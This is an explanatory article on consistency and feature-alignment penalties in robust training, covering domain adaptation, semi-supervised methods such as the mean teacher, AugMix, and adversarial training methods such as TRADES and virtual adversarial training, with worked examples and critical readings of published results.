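# Consistency and feature-alignment penalties in robust training and domain adaptation

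## Training a model for data that changes

Consistency and feature-alignment penalties are terms that researchers add to a machine-learning model's training loss, the quantity that training minimizes, so that the model treats certain inputs alike. A **consistency loss** grows with the difference between the model's responses to an input and to an altered copy of it. An **alignment penalty** grows with the difference between the model's representations of two or more datasets, such as scans from two hospitals, without pairing individual inputs. Both are meant to make the model robust, so that it stays accurate when the data it is used on differ from its training data. Most of the work is on image recognition, though researchers have recently applied the same idea to language models.

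"Alignment" here means bringing representations closer together, where a representation is the vector of numbers that a layer of the network computes from an input. In AI safety, the word usually refers to whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Terminology varies even within the robustness literature. The survey *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (Liu, Chaudhary and Wang, 2023) gives "consistency loss" and "alignment regularization" as two names for the same paired penalty.

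### How a classifier learns the background

A neural network that classifies photographs as sea turtles or tortoises turns each photograph into a representation, layer by layer, and its last layer produces the **logits**, one score per class. The **softmax** function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Logits of 2 for turtle and 0 for tortoise become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. The task loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. In this example, the loss is 0.13 if the animal is a turtle and 2.13 if it is a tortoise.

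Training changes the network's weights step by step to lower the average of this loss over the n labelled photographs:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ its label, f the network and ℓ the task loss. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation.

Liu and colleagues describe photographs of sea turtles and tortoises in which most of the turtles have a blue background, because they live in the sea, while the tortoises have varied backgrounds. A marine biologist would tell the animals apart by their feet or shells. But blue water also predicts the label, and the average loss depends only on how good the predictions are, whatever part of the picture they rest on. A network that relies on the water can therefore reach a low loss. It will also score well on held-out photographs from the same collection, because those have the same backgrounds, but it will fail on a turtle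 that has crawled up a beach.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines a **spurious correlation** as a co-occurrence that is present during development and absent in deployment. It also points out that if two cues coincide perfectly in the data, as when every turtle is in water and every tortoise is on land, training alone cannot determine which cue the user cares about, so somebody has to supply that information.

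Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, produced the effect under controlled conditions. They placed images of six animated characters showing seven facial expressions on seven backgrounds, and correlated background with expression at ten strengths. The correlation held in the training and validation images but not in the test images. Most of the methods they compared did well when the correlation was weak and lost test accuracy as it grew. The images were greyscale and only 28 by 28 pixels, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to modern systems. But the design isolates the cause, because the researchers varied only the strength of the correlation.

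Larger models still had the problem in mid-2025. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 types of spurious correlation from real datasets of questions about images and tested 15 vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. The best model answered 37.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. That figure overstates how often such models fail on ordinary pictures, because the benchmark started from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. Stronger models have also appeared since. Still, in August 2026 *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposed a new remedy for models that rely on associations between objects and backgrounds.

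### What may change, and what data there are

Researchers have split the general problem into several settings, whose names vary between authors. A better way to sort the settings is by what may change at test time and what data the developers have during training. Mucsányi and colleagues organise the field in much the same way, and warn against comparing methods that had access to different data.

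Most of the settings use the idea of a **domain**, a source or context of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one drawing style. The labelled training data comes from the source domain, and the model has to work in the target domain.

In **domain adaptation**, the data changes from a source domain to a target domain that the developers know in advance. They have labelled source data, such as photographs of turtles and tortoises, and usually unlabelled target data, such as sketches of the same animals. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) state the goal as a low error rate on the target without any information about its labels.

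In **domain generalisation**, developers train a model without any data from the target domain. They have labelled data from several other domains, perhaps photographs, paintings and cartoons, and the model must then work on a domain that was absent from training, such as sketches. Using target data, even unlabelled, would make this domain adaptation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, note that developers must assume that some statistical regularity common to the training domains also holds in the new one, and that methods differ in which regularity they rely on. Definitions vary, and *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025), a survey, also counts training on a single source domain as domain generalisation.

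In **adversarial robustness**, the domain stays the same, but an opponent may alter each test input, within a small allowed range, in whatever way does most damage. An **adversarial example** is an altered input that makes the model err. The usual limit is a maximum distance ε between an input x and its altered version x′, written d(x′, x) ≤ ε. In experiments on small colour images, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) limits the change in each pixel value to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 8 of 255 brightness levels, which a person would hardly notice. Developers need only an ordinary labelled training set, since they can make altered copies themselves. They report two results: **clean accuracy**, on unaltered inputs, and **robust accuracy**, when each input may be altered in the worst allowed way. Robust accuracy can never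 exceed clean accuracy, because the opponent can always leave an input unaltered.

The turtle on the beach doesn't fit neatly into any of these settings, because turtles and sand both occur in the training photographs but not together. Mucsányi and colleagues use the term cross-bias generalisation for cases like this, where the test data combine familiar cues in unfamiliar ways. Developers can treat it as a domain problem if they know which habitat each photograph comes from. They can also paste the animals onto new backgrounds and train on the copies.

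All of these settings involve some **nuisance change**, a change to the input that should leave the correct answer unchanged. What counts as one depends on the task. Swapping sea for sand is a nuisance change for a program that identifies animals, but not for one that identifies habitats. It can also depend on the size of the change. In *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested classifiers on rotated images and reported separate results for rotations of up to 60 degrees either way, the range in which an image very likely keeps its label. Liu and colleagues conclude more generally that anyone who claims a model is robust has to specify what it is robust against.

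### The common form of the loss

Once the developers have settled on a nuisance change, they can put it into the training objective:

**total loss = task loss + λ × discrepancy**

The discrepancy measures how differently the network treats inputs that it should treat alike. The penalty weight λ sets how much the discrepancy counts relative to the task loss. Setting λ = 0 removes the penalty and gives ordinary training.

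Suppose the network gives a turtle at sea the logits 2 and 0, as before. The developers make a copy of the picture with sand in place of the sea, and the network gives the copy the logits 0.5 and 1. It therefore classifies the animal as a tortoise and gives "turtle" a probability of only 0.38. If the discrepancy is the squared distance between the two vectors of logits, it equals (2 − 0.5)² + (0 − 1)² = 3.25. With λ = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.325 to a task loss of 0.127, for a total of 0.452. Most of the loss comes from the penalty, so the next training steps will mainly push the two pictures' logits closer together.

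Unlike the task loss, this discrepancy does not use the label. Zhang and colleagues note that developers can therefore compute such a penalty on unlabelled data too. This is essential in unsupervised domain adaptation, where the target data have no labels.

Four choices turn the template into a particular method.

**Pairs or distributions.** The turtle at sea and its copy on sand form a pair, so the penalty can compare them directly. A collection of photographs and a collection of sketches contain no such pairs, because no sketch shows the same animal in the same pose as a given photograph, so the penalty has to compare the collections as wholes. The simplest version is what Mucsányi and colleagues call moment matching, in which the developers compute the mean and variance of the features in each domain and penalise the differences. Labelled source examples contribute to both the task loss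 and the penalty, while unlabelled target examples contribute only to the penalty. A penalty on whole collections is weaker than a paired one because it constrains where the sketches lie as a group but not which sketch ends up near which photograph.

**The source of the altered data.** Altering data at random takes the least compute. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) applies short random chains of operations such as rotation to an image and blends the results with the original. Developers can instead search for the worst-case alteration. They hold the network fixed and change the input in small steps within an allowed range, each in the direction that most increases the loss or the discrepancy. This takes more compute because every step needs its own pass through the network. Intermediate options include trying a short list of transformations and keeping the most harmful one.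 In the domain settings, the second body of data comes from another domain and is not altered.

A penalty can act on a hidden representation, the logits or the softmax probabilities, and these are not equivalent. For example, adding 3 to both logits turns (2, 0) into (5, 3) but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a squared-distance penalty between the two outputs is 18 on the logits and 0 on the probabilities. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) applies the penalty to the logits. Wang and colleagues (2022) compared paired penalties on two small image datasets and also got substantially better results with the logits than with the probabilities or the layer just before the logits.

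Common measures for comparing vectors are the sum of absolute differences (the ℓ1 norm), the squared distance (squared ℓ2) and the cosine of the angle between them. For probabilities, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the distributions p and q agree. It is not symmetric. For the two turtle pictures, it is 0.55 in one direction and 0.71 in the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric because it compares each distribution with their average. For whole domains, *Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016) compares covariance matrices, which record how the features vary together. Ganin and colleagues instead train a second classifier to guess the domain from the features. If it cannot do better than chance, the domains look alike, at least to a classifier of that kind.

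Six well-known methods fill in the template as follows. Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES, and Ganin and colleagues introduced DANN (domain-adversarial neural network). V-REx trains a model on several domains.

| Method | Things compared | Source of the second data | Layer | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | An image and two altered copies | Random alteration | Softmax probabilities | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
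| Adversarial logit pairing | An image and its altered copy | Worst-case search | Logits | Squared distance |
| TRADES | An image and its altered copy | Worst-case search | Softmax probabilities | Cross-entropy or KL divergence |
| Deep CORAL | Source and target distributions | Another domain | Logits, in the original experiments | Squared difference of covariances |
| DANN | Source and target distributions | Another domain | Hidden representation | Loss of a domain classifier |
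| V-REx | Average task losses of the training domains | Other training domains | None: the loss itself | Variance |

V-REx fits the template only loosely, since it compares one number per domain rather than representations. Liu and colleagues write DANN as the task loss minus λ times the domain classifier's loss, because a high classifier loss means that the domains are hard to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues divide their penalty by λ where most others multiply, so a larger λ in their formulas means a weaker penalty.

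## Matching an input with its altered copy

When developers can make the altered data themselves, they can compare each input directly with its altered copy. This requires one more pass through the network and one more loss term than ordinary training.

### One training step

Take a network that sorts photographs into sea turtles, tortoises and terrapins. One training step on a photograph of a turtle runs as follows.

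1. Draw the photograph and its label from the training set.
2. Make a copy with a nuisance change, such as a small rotation or a shift in colour.
3. Run both pictures through the network with the same weights. Suppose the original gets the probabilities p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the copy gets q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).
4. Compute the task loss on the original, −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.357.
5. Measure the difference between the two outputs. The squared distance is 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.06.
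6. Multiply the difference by λ and add it to the task loss. With λ = 1, the total is 0.417.
7. Compute how the total depends on each of the network's weights, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

In practice, each step averages over a batch of pictures, often a hundred or more.

Developers could instead use plain data augmentation, which adds the copy to the training set with the label "turtle". This raises the copy's turtle probability but never compares the copy with the original, so the model can still divide the remaining probability between tortoise and terrapin differently for the two inputs. Many methods train on the copy's label and also penalise the difference between the two predictions.

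The recipe also works outside image classification. In *Pseudodata-guided Invariant Representation Learning Boosts the Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Wu, Nie and colleagues (2026) predict how enzymes act on other molecules. They hide 10% of the amino acids in an enzyme's sequence, also alter the molecule's description, and penalise the squared distance between the representations of the original and altered pairs. One of their tasks is to predict the Michaelis constant, the concentration at which an enzyme works at half its top speed. On the enzymes least similar to the training data, the penalty raised the share of variance that their best base model explained from 0.472 to 0.519. The share stayed between 0.501 and 0.519 as they varied the penalty's weight, λ, from 0.005 to 50. Such a small change over a ten-thousandfold range is odd, and the tables give no spread between runs, so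 some of the gain may not come from the penalty.

### Learning from unlabelled images

Step 5 doesn't use the label. This is why the loss became popular in semi-supervised learning, where developers have a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, proposed a simple version called the **Π-model**. It alters every image twice at random and runs both versions through the network with different dropout, which means that a different random subset of units is switched off each time. For a batch B of images and C classes, the loss is

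−(1/|B|) Σ log zᵢ[yᵢ] + w(t) · (1/(C|B|)) Σ ‖zᵢ − z̃ᵢ‖²

where zᵢ and z̃ᵢ are the two vectors of softmax probabilities for image i. The first sum covers only the labelled images and the second covers all of them. The penalty weight w(t) starts at zero and rises over the first 80 passes through the data. Laine and Aila found a slow rise very important, because otherwise the network easily got stuck in a solution with no meaningful classification, a form of collapse.

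Laine and Aila describe the Π-model as a special case of a loss that Sajjadi and colleagues had recently introduced, and as a simplification of an earlier design called the ladder network.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Laine and Aila kept 4,000 of the 50,000 labels. The Π-model cut the error rate from 34.85% to 12.36%, but the baseline was weak. Sajjadi and colleagues used much heavier distortions and a different pooling method, and reached 13.60% from the labelled images alone. Adding their consistency loss lowered the error only to 11.29%. Good augmentation can therefore deliver much of the benefit that would be attributed to the penalty if the baseline were weak.

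Making two predictions agree can help even when the correct answer is unknown. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, compare the process to label propagation, in which labels spread from labelled examples to similar ones nearby. The consistency loss penalizes changes in the network's prediction within the neighbourhood of any image, labelled or not. This moves class boundaries away from the images and into the gaps between groups of them. It works if similar images usually belong to the same class.

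### Stop-gradient and the teacher copy

The penalty in the turtle example falls if the copy's turtle probability rises from 0.5 towards 0.7, but also if the original's drops from 0.7 towards 0.5, which makes the better answer worse. Developers can prevent this with a **stop-gradient**, which treats the original's output as a fixed number when computing the update. The update is then calculated to change only the copy's output, though the original's still moves somewhat because both pictures go through the same weights. The Π-model has no stop-gradient, so its update is calculated to change both outputs.

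With one side fixed, developers are free to choose a better target than the network's latest guess. Laine and Aila's second method, **temporal ensembling**, keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image:

Z ← αZ + (1 − α)z

Temporal ensembling divides the running average Z by 1 − αᵗ, where t counts the passes through the data, to correct for starting the average at zero. Because the target comes from earlier passes, each step needs only one run through the network, which makes training about twice as fast. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the error with 500 labels was 5.12%, compared with 6.65% for the Π-model. On CIFAR-10, the improvement was only 0.2 percentage points.

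The weakness of temporal ensembling is that each target changes only once per pass through the data, which is slow for a large dataset. Tarvainen and Valpola therefore average the network's weights instead of its predictions. Their **mean teacher** consists of two networks with the same structure. The student learns by gradient descent, and the teacher's weights θ′ follow the student's weights θ:

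θ′ₜ = αθ′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)θₜ

With α = 0.999, the teacher's weights are roughly an average of the student's over the last thousand steps. The consistency loss is the squared difference between their outputs, and its gradient changes only the student. The loss helped mainly when labels were scarce. On SVHN with 250 labels, training on the labels alone gave an error of 27.77%, compared with 9.69% for the Π-model and 4.35% for the mean teacher. With all 73,257 labels, both methods had an error of 2.50%, compared with 2.75% without a consistency loss. On fully labelled CIFAR-10, both did slightly worse than ordinary training.

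Tarvainen and Valpola also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. With neither image alterations nor dropout, the results were poor even when a teacher was used, so the averaging could not replace the random changes. They also warn of confirmation bias. The model generates its own targets, which may be wrong, and if the penalty is weighted too heavily, the student keeps reproducing the errors instead of learning from the labels. Virtual adversarial training, which appeared at about the same time, searches for a damaging alteration instead of drawing one at random.

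### From unlabelled images to an unlabelled domain

In semi-supervised learning, the labelled and unlabelled images come from the same domain. The same consistency loss can be used for domain adaptation when the unlabelled images come from a different domain. *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation* (French, 2017) adapted the mean teacher in this way and won that year's VisDA challenge in visual domain adaptation. The student learns the task from labelled source images, while the consistency loss trains it to agree with the teacher on altered versions of the target images.

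The method needed further changes for harder cases, such as adapting from handwritten digits to house numbers. One change involves batch normalisation, a layer that rescales features by the mean and variance of the current batch. According to the survey *Semantic Image Segmentation* (2023), the method draws separate batches from the source and the target, so that each domain is rescaled by its own statistics. The survey also describes later versions for segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image, such as a medical scan.

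This approach pairs each sketch with an altered copy of itself, so it doesn't matter that no sketch matches a given photograph. But the penalty then never compares sketches with photographs. Only the shared weights connect the two domains, so the method depends on the network classifying a fair number of target images correctly early on. If it misclassifies most sketched turtles as tortoises, the teacher will pass that error on to the student.

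### Measuring the difference

The squared distance in step 5 is one of several options. The table gives the usual measures for the same two outputs, using natural logarithms and m = (p + q)/2 = (0.6, 0.25, 0.15).

| Measure | Formula | Value for p and q |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 distance | Σ abs(pᵢ − qᵢ) | 0.4 |
| Squared ℓ2 distance | Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² | 0.06 |
| Cosine similarity | Σ pᵢqᵢ / (‖p‖ ‖q‖) | 0.949, or 0.051 as the penalty 1 − cosine |
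| KL(p‖q) | Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) | 0.085 |
| KL(q‖p) | Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) | 0.092 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) | 0.022 |

The values are on different scales, so λ = 1 means something different for each measure. The measures also weigh the same disagreement differently. The gap of 0.2 in the turtle probability makes up half of the ℓ1 distance but two thirds of the squared distance, because squaring emphasises large gaps. KL divergence depends on probability ratios and has no upper limit. It becomes infinite if q gives zero probability to a class that has nonzero probability under p. Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, between two distributions. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the logits (2, 0) and (4, 0) have a cosine of 1, although the first pair gives the first class a probability of 0.88 and the second gives it 0.98.

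The choice of layer interacts with the choice of measure, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the example, using the logarithms of p and q as logits gives (−0.36, −1.61, −2.30) and (−0.69, −1.20, −1.61), and the squared distance between them is 0.76. Adding 1 to each of the copy's logits leaves q unchanged, so KL(p‖q) stays at 0.085, but the squared distance rises to 5.28. A squared-distance penalty on the logits therefore also restricts shifts that don't affect the prediction.

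Logits have an advantage when the network is confident. The logits (10, 0) and (5, 0) give probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.993 for the first class. The squared distance between the two outputs is 25 for the logits but less than 0.0001 for the probabilities, which is too small to have much effect on training. In *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) recommend logits for a related reason, to give the penalty more influence on the weight updates. They also prefer the squared distance to ℓ1 because ℓ1 has no derivative at zero.

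### AugMix and its three-way loss

AugMix, published in 2019, was designed for photographs with noise, blur or bad weather. The paper reports the effect of the consistency loss separately from that of the altered images.

To alter an image, Hendrycks and colleagues build three chains of one to three random operations each. They average the three results with random weights, then blend the average with the original in a random proportion. A long chain of distortions can make an image unrecognisable, but the blending keeps the result close to the original while allowing a lot of variety. They left out every operation that overlapped with the test corruptions, such as changes in contrast or added noise, so the test measured robustness to unfamiliar changes.

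They make two such copies of each image and compare all three sets of probabilities:

task loss on the original + λ · ⅓ [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)]

where M is the average of the three distributions. This is the three-way Jensen–Shannon divergence. Hendrycks and colleagues interpret it as follows: if someone draws a class at random from one of the three distributions, the divergence is the average amount of information that the class reveals about which distribution it came from. If the three agree, it reveals nothing. One copy gave worse results than two, and a third added little.

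The table shows their error rates on corrupted images, for one type of network. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| Random chains of operations | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Random chains and consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed chains | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixed chains and consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

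The consistency loss helped in all four comparisons, by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points, but most of the improvement came from the altered images. On CIFAR-10, mixing alone reduced error by 13.8 points, compared with 15.7 for the complete method. The loss also requires the network to process three images for every photograph, so some of its benefit could come from the extra computation.

Researchers have continued to use the Jensen–Shannon term since the original experiments. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) applied it to vision transformers, a newer type of image network, with the same penalty weight as AugMix, 12. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) includes AugMix among its training methods.

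### Allowing some differences

All of these losses reach zero only when the outputs are identical. This may be stricter than necessary, since a blurred horse looks different from a sharp one. Jing, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *Order-preserving Consistency Regularization for Domain Adaptation and Generalization*, argue that matching representations is too strict, while matching only the most likely class is too loose. In their example, a network ranks the classes for a picture of a horse as horse, donkey, mouse, but after the picture is altered, it ranks them as horse, mouse, donkey. The top class is the same, but the ranking no longer reflects that horses look more like donkeys than like mice.

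Their solution penalises only the part of the change that affects the ranking. They treat the copy's representation zₐ as a mixture of the original's representation zₒ and a residual zₙ:

zₐ = s·zₒ + (1 − s)·zₙ

The share s lies between 0 and 1 and grows during training. The method solves this equation for the residual zₙ, feeds zₙ to the network's last layer and penalises any departure from equal probabilities for all classes. If the probabilities become exactly equal, the residual gets the same score K for every class. The copy's score for each class is then s times the original's score plus the constant (1 − s)K. Because s is positive and the constant is the same for every class, the classes keep their original ranking, though the network may be less certain.

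Jing and colleagues tested this on PACS, a dataset of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, training on three of the styles and testing on the fourth. Average accuracy was 80.6% for the plain network, 82.2% with matched representations, 83.7% with matched predictions and 85.5% with the order-preserving loss. Matching representations raised accuracy on sketches from 70.7% to 78.6% but lowered it on photographs from 96.1% to 93.5%.

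A second experiment gives more direct evidence for the explanation. On Office-Home, a dataset of pictures of 65 kinds of object, the order-preserving loss improved an existing adaptation method's accuracy by only 1.0 point when the first guess had to be right, but by 2.8 points when the correct answer only had to be among the top five. This difference would be expected if the loss mainly protects the order of the lower-ranked classes. The authors acknowledge that their method fails when the alterations are unrelated to the difference between the domains.

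A network can also give two pictures the same answer for different reasons. It might recognise a motorcycle by its wheels in one picture and by the road in the mirror image. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, therefore compare attributions, which mark the parts of an image that a prediction rests on. When the image flips, its attribution should flip with it:

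A(t(x)) ≈ t(A(x))

where t is the flip or another geometric change and A(x) is the attribution. To find the attribution, they divide the image into 16 regions and add regions one at a time, each time choosing the one that best supports the prediction. This search involves discrete choices, which gradient descent cannot adjust directly. They replace the comparison with a ranking loss: at each step on the altered image, the region that corresponds to the original choice has to score higher than the other candidates by a set margin.

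The attributions became more stable. On a 100-class dataset, a score for their overlap before and after flipping rose from 0.14 to 0.27. The effect on accuracy was small and mixed. For the network ResNet-50, accuracy rose by 0.69 points on rotated images and 0.85 points on rescaled ones, but fell by 0.12 points on unaltered ones. For ConvNeXt-B, accuracy fell slightly on rotated and cropped images. Jiao and colleagues do not report how much these figures varied between runs, and their paper still contains drafting notes, including a reminder to verify the name of a metric. The paper provides better evidence that developers can train a network to use consistent parts of an image than that such training improves accuracy.

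### A comparison of six measures

The 2022 study by Wang and colleagues compared six measures under the same conditions, on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Most papers test one measure against older methods that also differ in other respects. The six measures were ℓ1, squared ℓ2, cosine, KL and two that compare whole batches of originals and copies, the Wasserstein-1 distance and a discriminator. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the least total movement that turns one set of outputs into the other, and the discriminator is a small classifier trained to distinguish originals from copies.

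The researchers altered images by removing fine texture, rotating them by up to 60 degrees, or changing the contrast to darken them or turn them into negatives. They trained the network on only the original and one altered version of each image, such as the 60-degree rotation. Robust accuracy was the share of test images for which the network classified every version correctly, including rotations of 15, 30 and 45 degrees. For each measure, the researchers tried eight penalty weights from 10⁻⁷ to 1 and reported the one with the highest robust accuracy, averaged over three random seeds.

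They also designed an **invariance test**, because a network can classify all versions correctly while representing them quite differently. It works as follows:

1. Take all test images with the same label and make all t versions of each.
2. For each picture in this pool, find the t pictures to which the network responds most similarly.
3. Count what share of these are versions of the same image.
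4. Average the shares over all pictures and labels.

A score of 100% means that the versions of each image are always closer to each other than to any other image. A collapsed network, which gives every picture the same output, can't score high because its outputs don't distinguish the versions of one image from other images. But a good classifier may also score low, even if rotation hardly affects it, because it may give all pictures of dogs nearly the same output.

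The CIFAR-10 results are below. Each cell gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the invariance score, in per cent.

| Training | Texture | Rotation | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 88.5 / 38.3 / 44.7 | 88.5 / 15.3 / 47.3 | 88.5 / 54.5 / 53.1 |
| Augmentation only | 86.3 / 76.5 / 94.1 | 81.1 / 49.0 / 54.6 | 85.2 / 77.7 / 67.5 |
| + ℓ1 | 82.8 / 79.1 / 100 | 80.3 / 50.7 / 40.7 | 88.8 / 83.1 / 69.8 |
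| + squared ℓ2 | 82.0 / 79.4 / 100 | 78.1 / 51.1 / 55.2 | 86.9 / 83.4 / 71.3 |
| + cosine | 86.8 / 76.8 / 94.2 | 80.7 / 47.0 / 55.7 | 89.6 / 80.7 / 53.6 |
| + KL | 84.6 / 75.6 / 96.7 | 80.4 / 46.6 / 55.5 | 83.4 / 79.5 / 73.0 |
| + Wasserstein-1 | 86.8 / 76.8 / 93.4 | 87.5 / 49.4 / 55.7 | 87.2 / 82.8 / 74.6 |
| + discriminator | 86.5 / 77.3 / 95.4 | 83.7 / 47.7 / 54.5 | 89.7 / 80.8 / 66.6 |

As with AugMix, augmentation accounted for most of the improvement. Of the penalties, squared ℓ2 gave the highest robust accuracy for all three changes, but it sometimes lowered clean accuracy. On rotation, it raised robust accuracy from 49.0% to 51.1% while clean accuracy fell from 81.1% to 78.1%. Someone who cares about both might prefer the Wasserstein distance, which gave 49.4% robust accuracy and 87.5% clean accuracy. The ℓ1 penalty lowered the invariance score on rotation to 40.7%, below that of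 the network trained without rotated images.

On MNIST, nearly every method scored above 90% on most tests. With the texture change, however, KL averaged only 68.7%, with a spread of 41 points. One of its three runs probably failed completely, since two runs near 98% and one at 10%, the level of random guessing, would give those figures. With the contrast change, the discriminator reached a robust accuracy of 97.7% but an invariance score of only 20.0%, compared with 37.5% for augmentation alone. This supports the paper's point that robust accuracy and invariance are different properties.

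Wang and colleagues conclude that squared ℓ2 on the logits is the best general choice, although their theorem concerns ℓ1. There is fairly good evidence that this penalty helps. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy by 2.9 points for texture and 5.7 points for contrast, well beyond the spread between seeds. The evidence that it is better than ℓ1 is weak, because its lead in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 0.3 or 0.4 points in each case, which is too small to establish with three seeds. On rotation, the ℓ1 runs had a spread of 2.6 points. On MNIST, cosine had slightly higher robust accuracy than squared ℓ2 for two of the three changes.

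The selection of the penalty weight is a further problem. Each measure was tried at eight weights and the one with the highest robust accuracy was chosen, while augmentation alone has no penalty weight to tune. The best of eight noisy results tends to look better than it is. At the smallest weight, 10⁻⁷, the penalty should have almost no effect, so the best of the eight settings should never be much worse than augmentation alone. Yet on rotation, KL and cosine ended up 2.4 and 2.0 points below it, which indicates how much noise there was. Squared ℓ2's gain of 2.1 points on the same test is about the same size as these unexplained losses. Choosing by robust accuracy also ignores clean accuracy, which may be one reason clean accuracy fell.

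The semi-supervised work offers some independent support for squared distances. Tarvainen and Valpola got better results with squared error than with KL divergence, and Laine and Aila found it slightly but consistently better than cross-entropy. However, both pairs applied it to the softmax probabilities, and Wang and colleagues found that their own penalties worked substantially worse on probabilities than on logits.

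## Consistency under adversarial perturbation

AugMix and similar methods choose alterations at random, whereas an adversary would look for the most damaging one. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) point out in *Virtual Adversarial Training* that a network trained with random noise often remains very vulnerable to small changes in one particular direction. Developers who want protection from an adversary therefore search for damaging changes during training.

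### Adversarial training

**Adversarial training** minimises the task loss on the worst allowed copy of each image:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights and δ for a change that moves no pixel by more than ε. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is **projected gradient descent** (PGD), which climbs the loss here, despite its name. One round of training goes as follows.

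1. Add a little random noise to the image to get a first copy x′.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute how the task loss depends on each pixel of x′.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step η, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. Return any pixel that has gone beyond ε to the edge of the allowed range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often ten times.
6. Update the weights to lower the task loss on the final copy.

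Steps 2 to 4 are the inner search, x′ ← Π[x′ + η · sign(∇ℓ(f(x′), y))], where Π is the projection. For example, a pixel might start at brightness 100 out of 255, with a limit of 8 and a step size η of 2. If brightening it keeps raising the loss, the search moves it to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection puts it back at 108.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Adversarial training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took Kannan and colleagues about six days on 53 graphics processors.

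Adversarial training greatly increases robustness but also causes a large loss of clean accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) reports that on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, an ordinary network had 95.2% clean accuracy and 0.8% robust accuracy, while an adversarially trained one had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy.

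Plain adversarial training has no consistency loss. It trains the model to predict the label from the attacked copy of an image, and the original image is not used in the loss. Four well-known methods add the original image to the loss, including misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART). They differ in which input they use to compute the task loss and in what the inner search maximises.

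| Method | Input in the task loss | Inner search maximises | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | x′ | Task loss | None |
| Virtual adversarial training | x, if it has a label | KL(p(x)‖p(x′)) | The same KL divergence |
| Adversarial logit pairing | x and x′ | Task loss | Squared distance between logits |
| TRADES | x | Divergence between p(x) and p(x′) | The same divergence |
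| MART | x′ | Task loss | KL(p(x)‖p(x′)), with more weight on images the network gets wrong |

Here p(x) is the vector of softmax probabilities for input x.

### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato and colleagues wanted a search that works on unlabelled images. They replaced the missing label with the network's current prediction, a "virtual" label, and looked for the change that moves the prediction furthest from it:

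task loss on labelled images + α · average over all images of max KL(p̂(x) ‖ p(x + r))

The maximum is over changes r of length at most ε. The hat on p̂(x) marks a stop-gradient, and α is the penalty weight. The main experiments all use α = 1 and tune only ε.

Unlike the search with labels, this search cannot use the gradient at r = 0 to choose a direction. The two predictions are identical there, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Close to this minimum, the divergence is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives at r = 0, so the most damaging direction is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue.

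Miyato and colleagues find this direction by power iteration. They take a random direction d, compute the gradient a tiny distance along it, and use the direction of that gradient as the new d. Suppose H has eigenvalue 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the random start is (0.6, 0.8). The gradient is then proportional to (5.4, 0.8), which points almost along the first axis. One iteration was enough in their experiments, so their method needed at most three times the computation of ordinary training.

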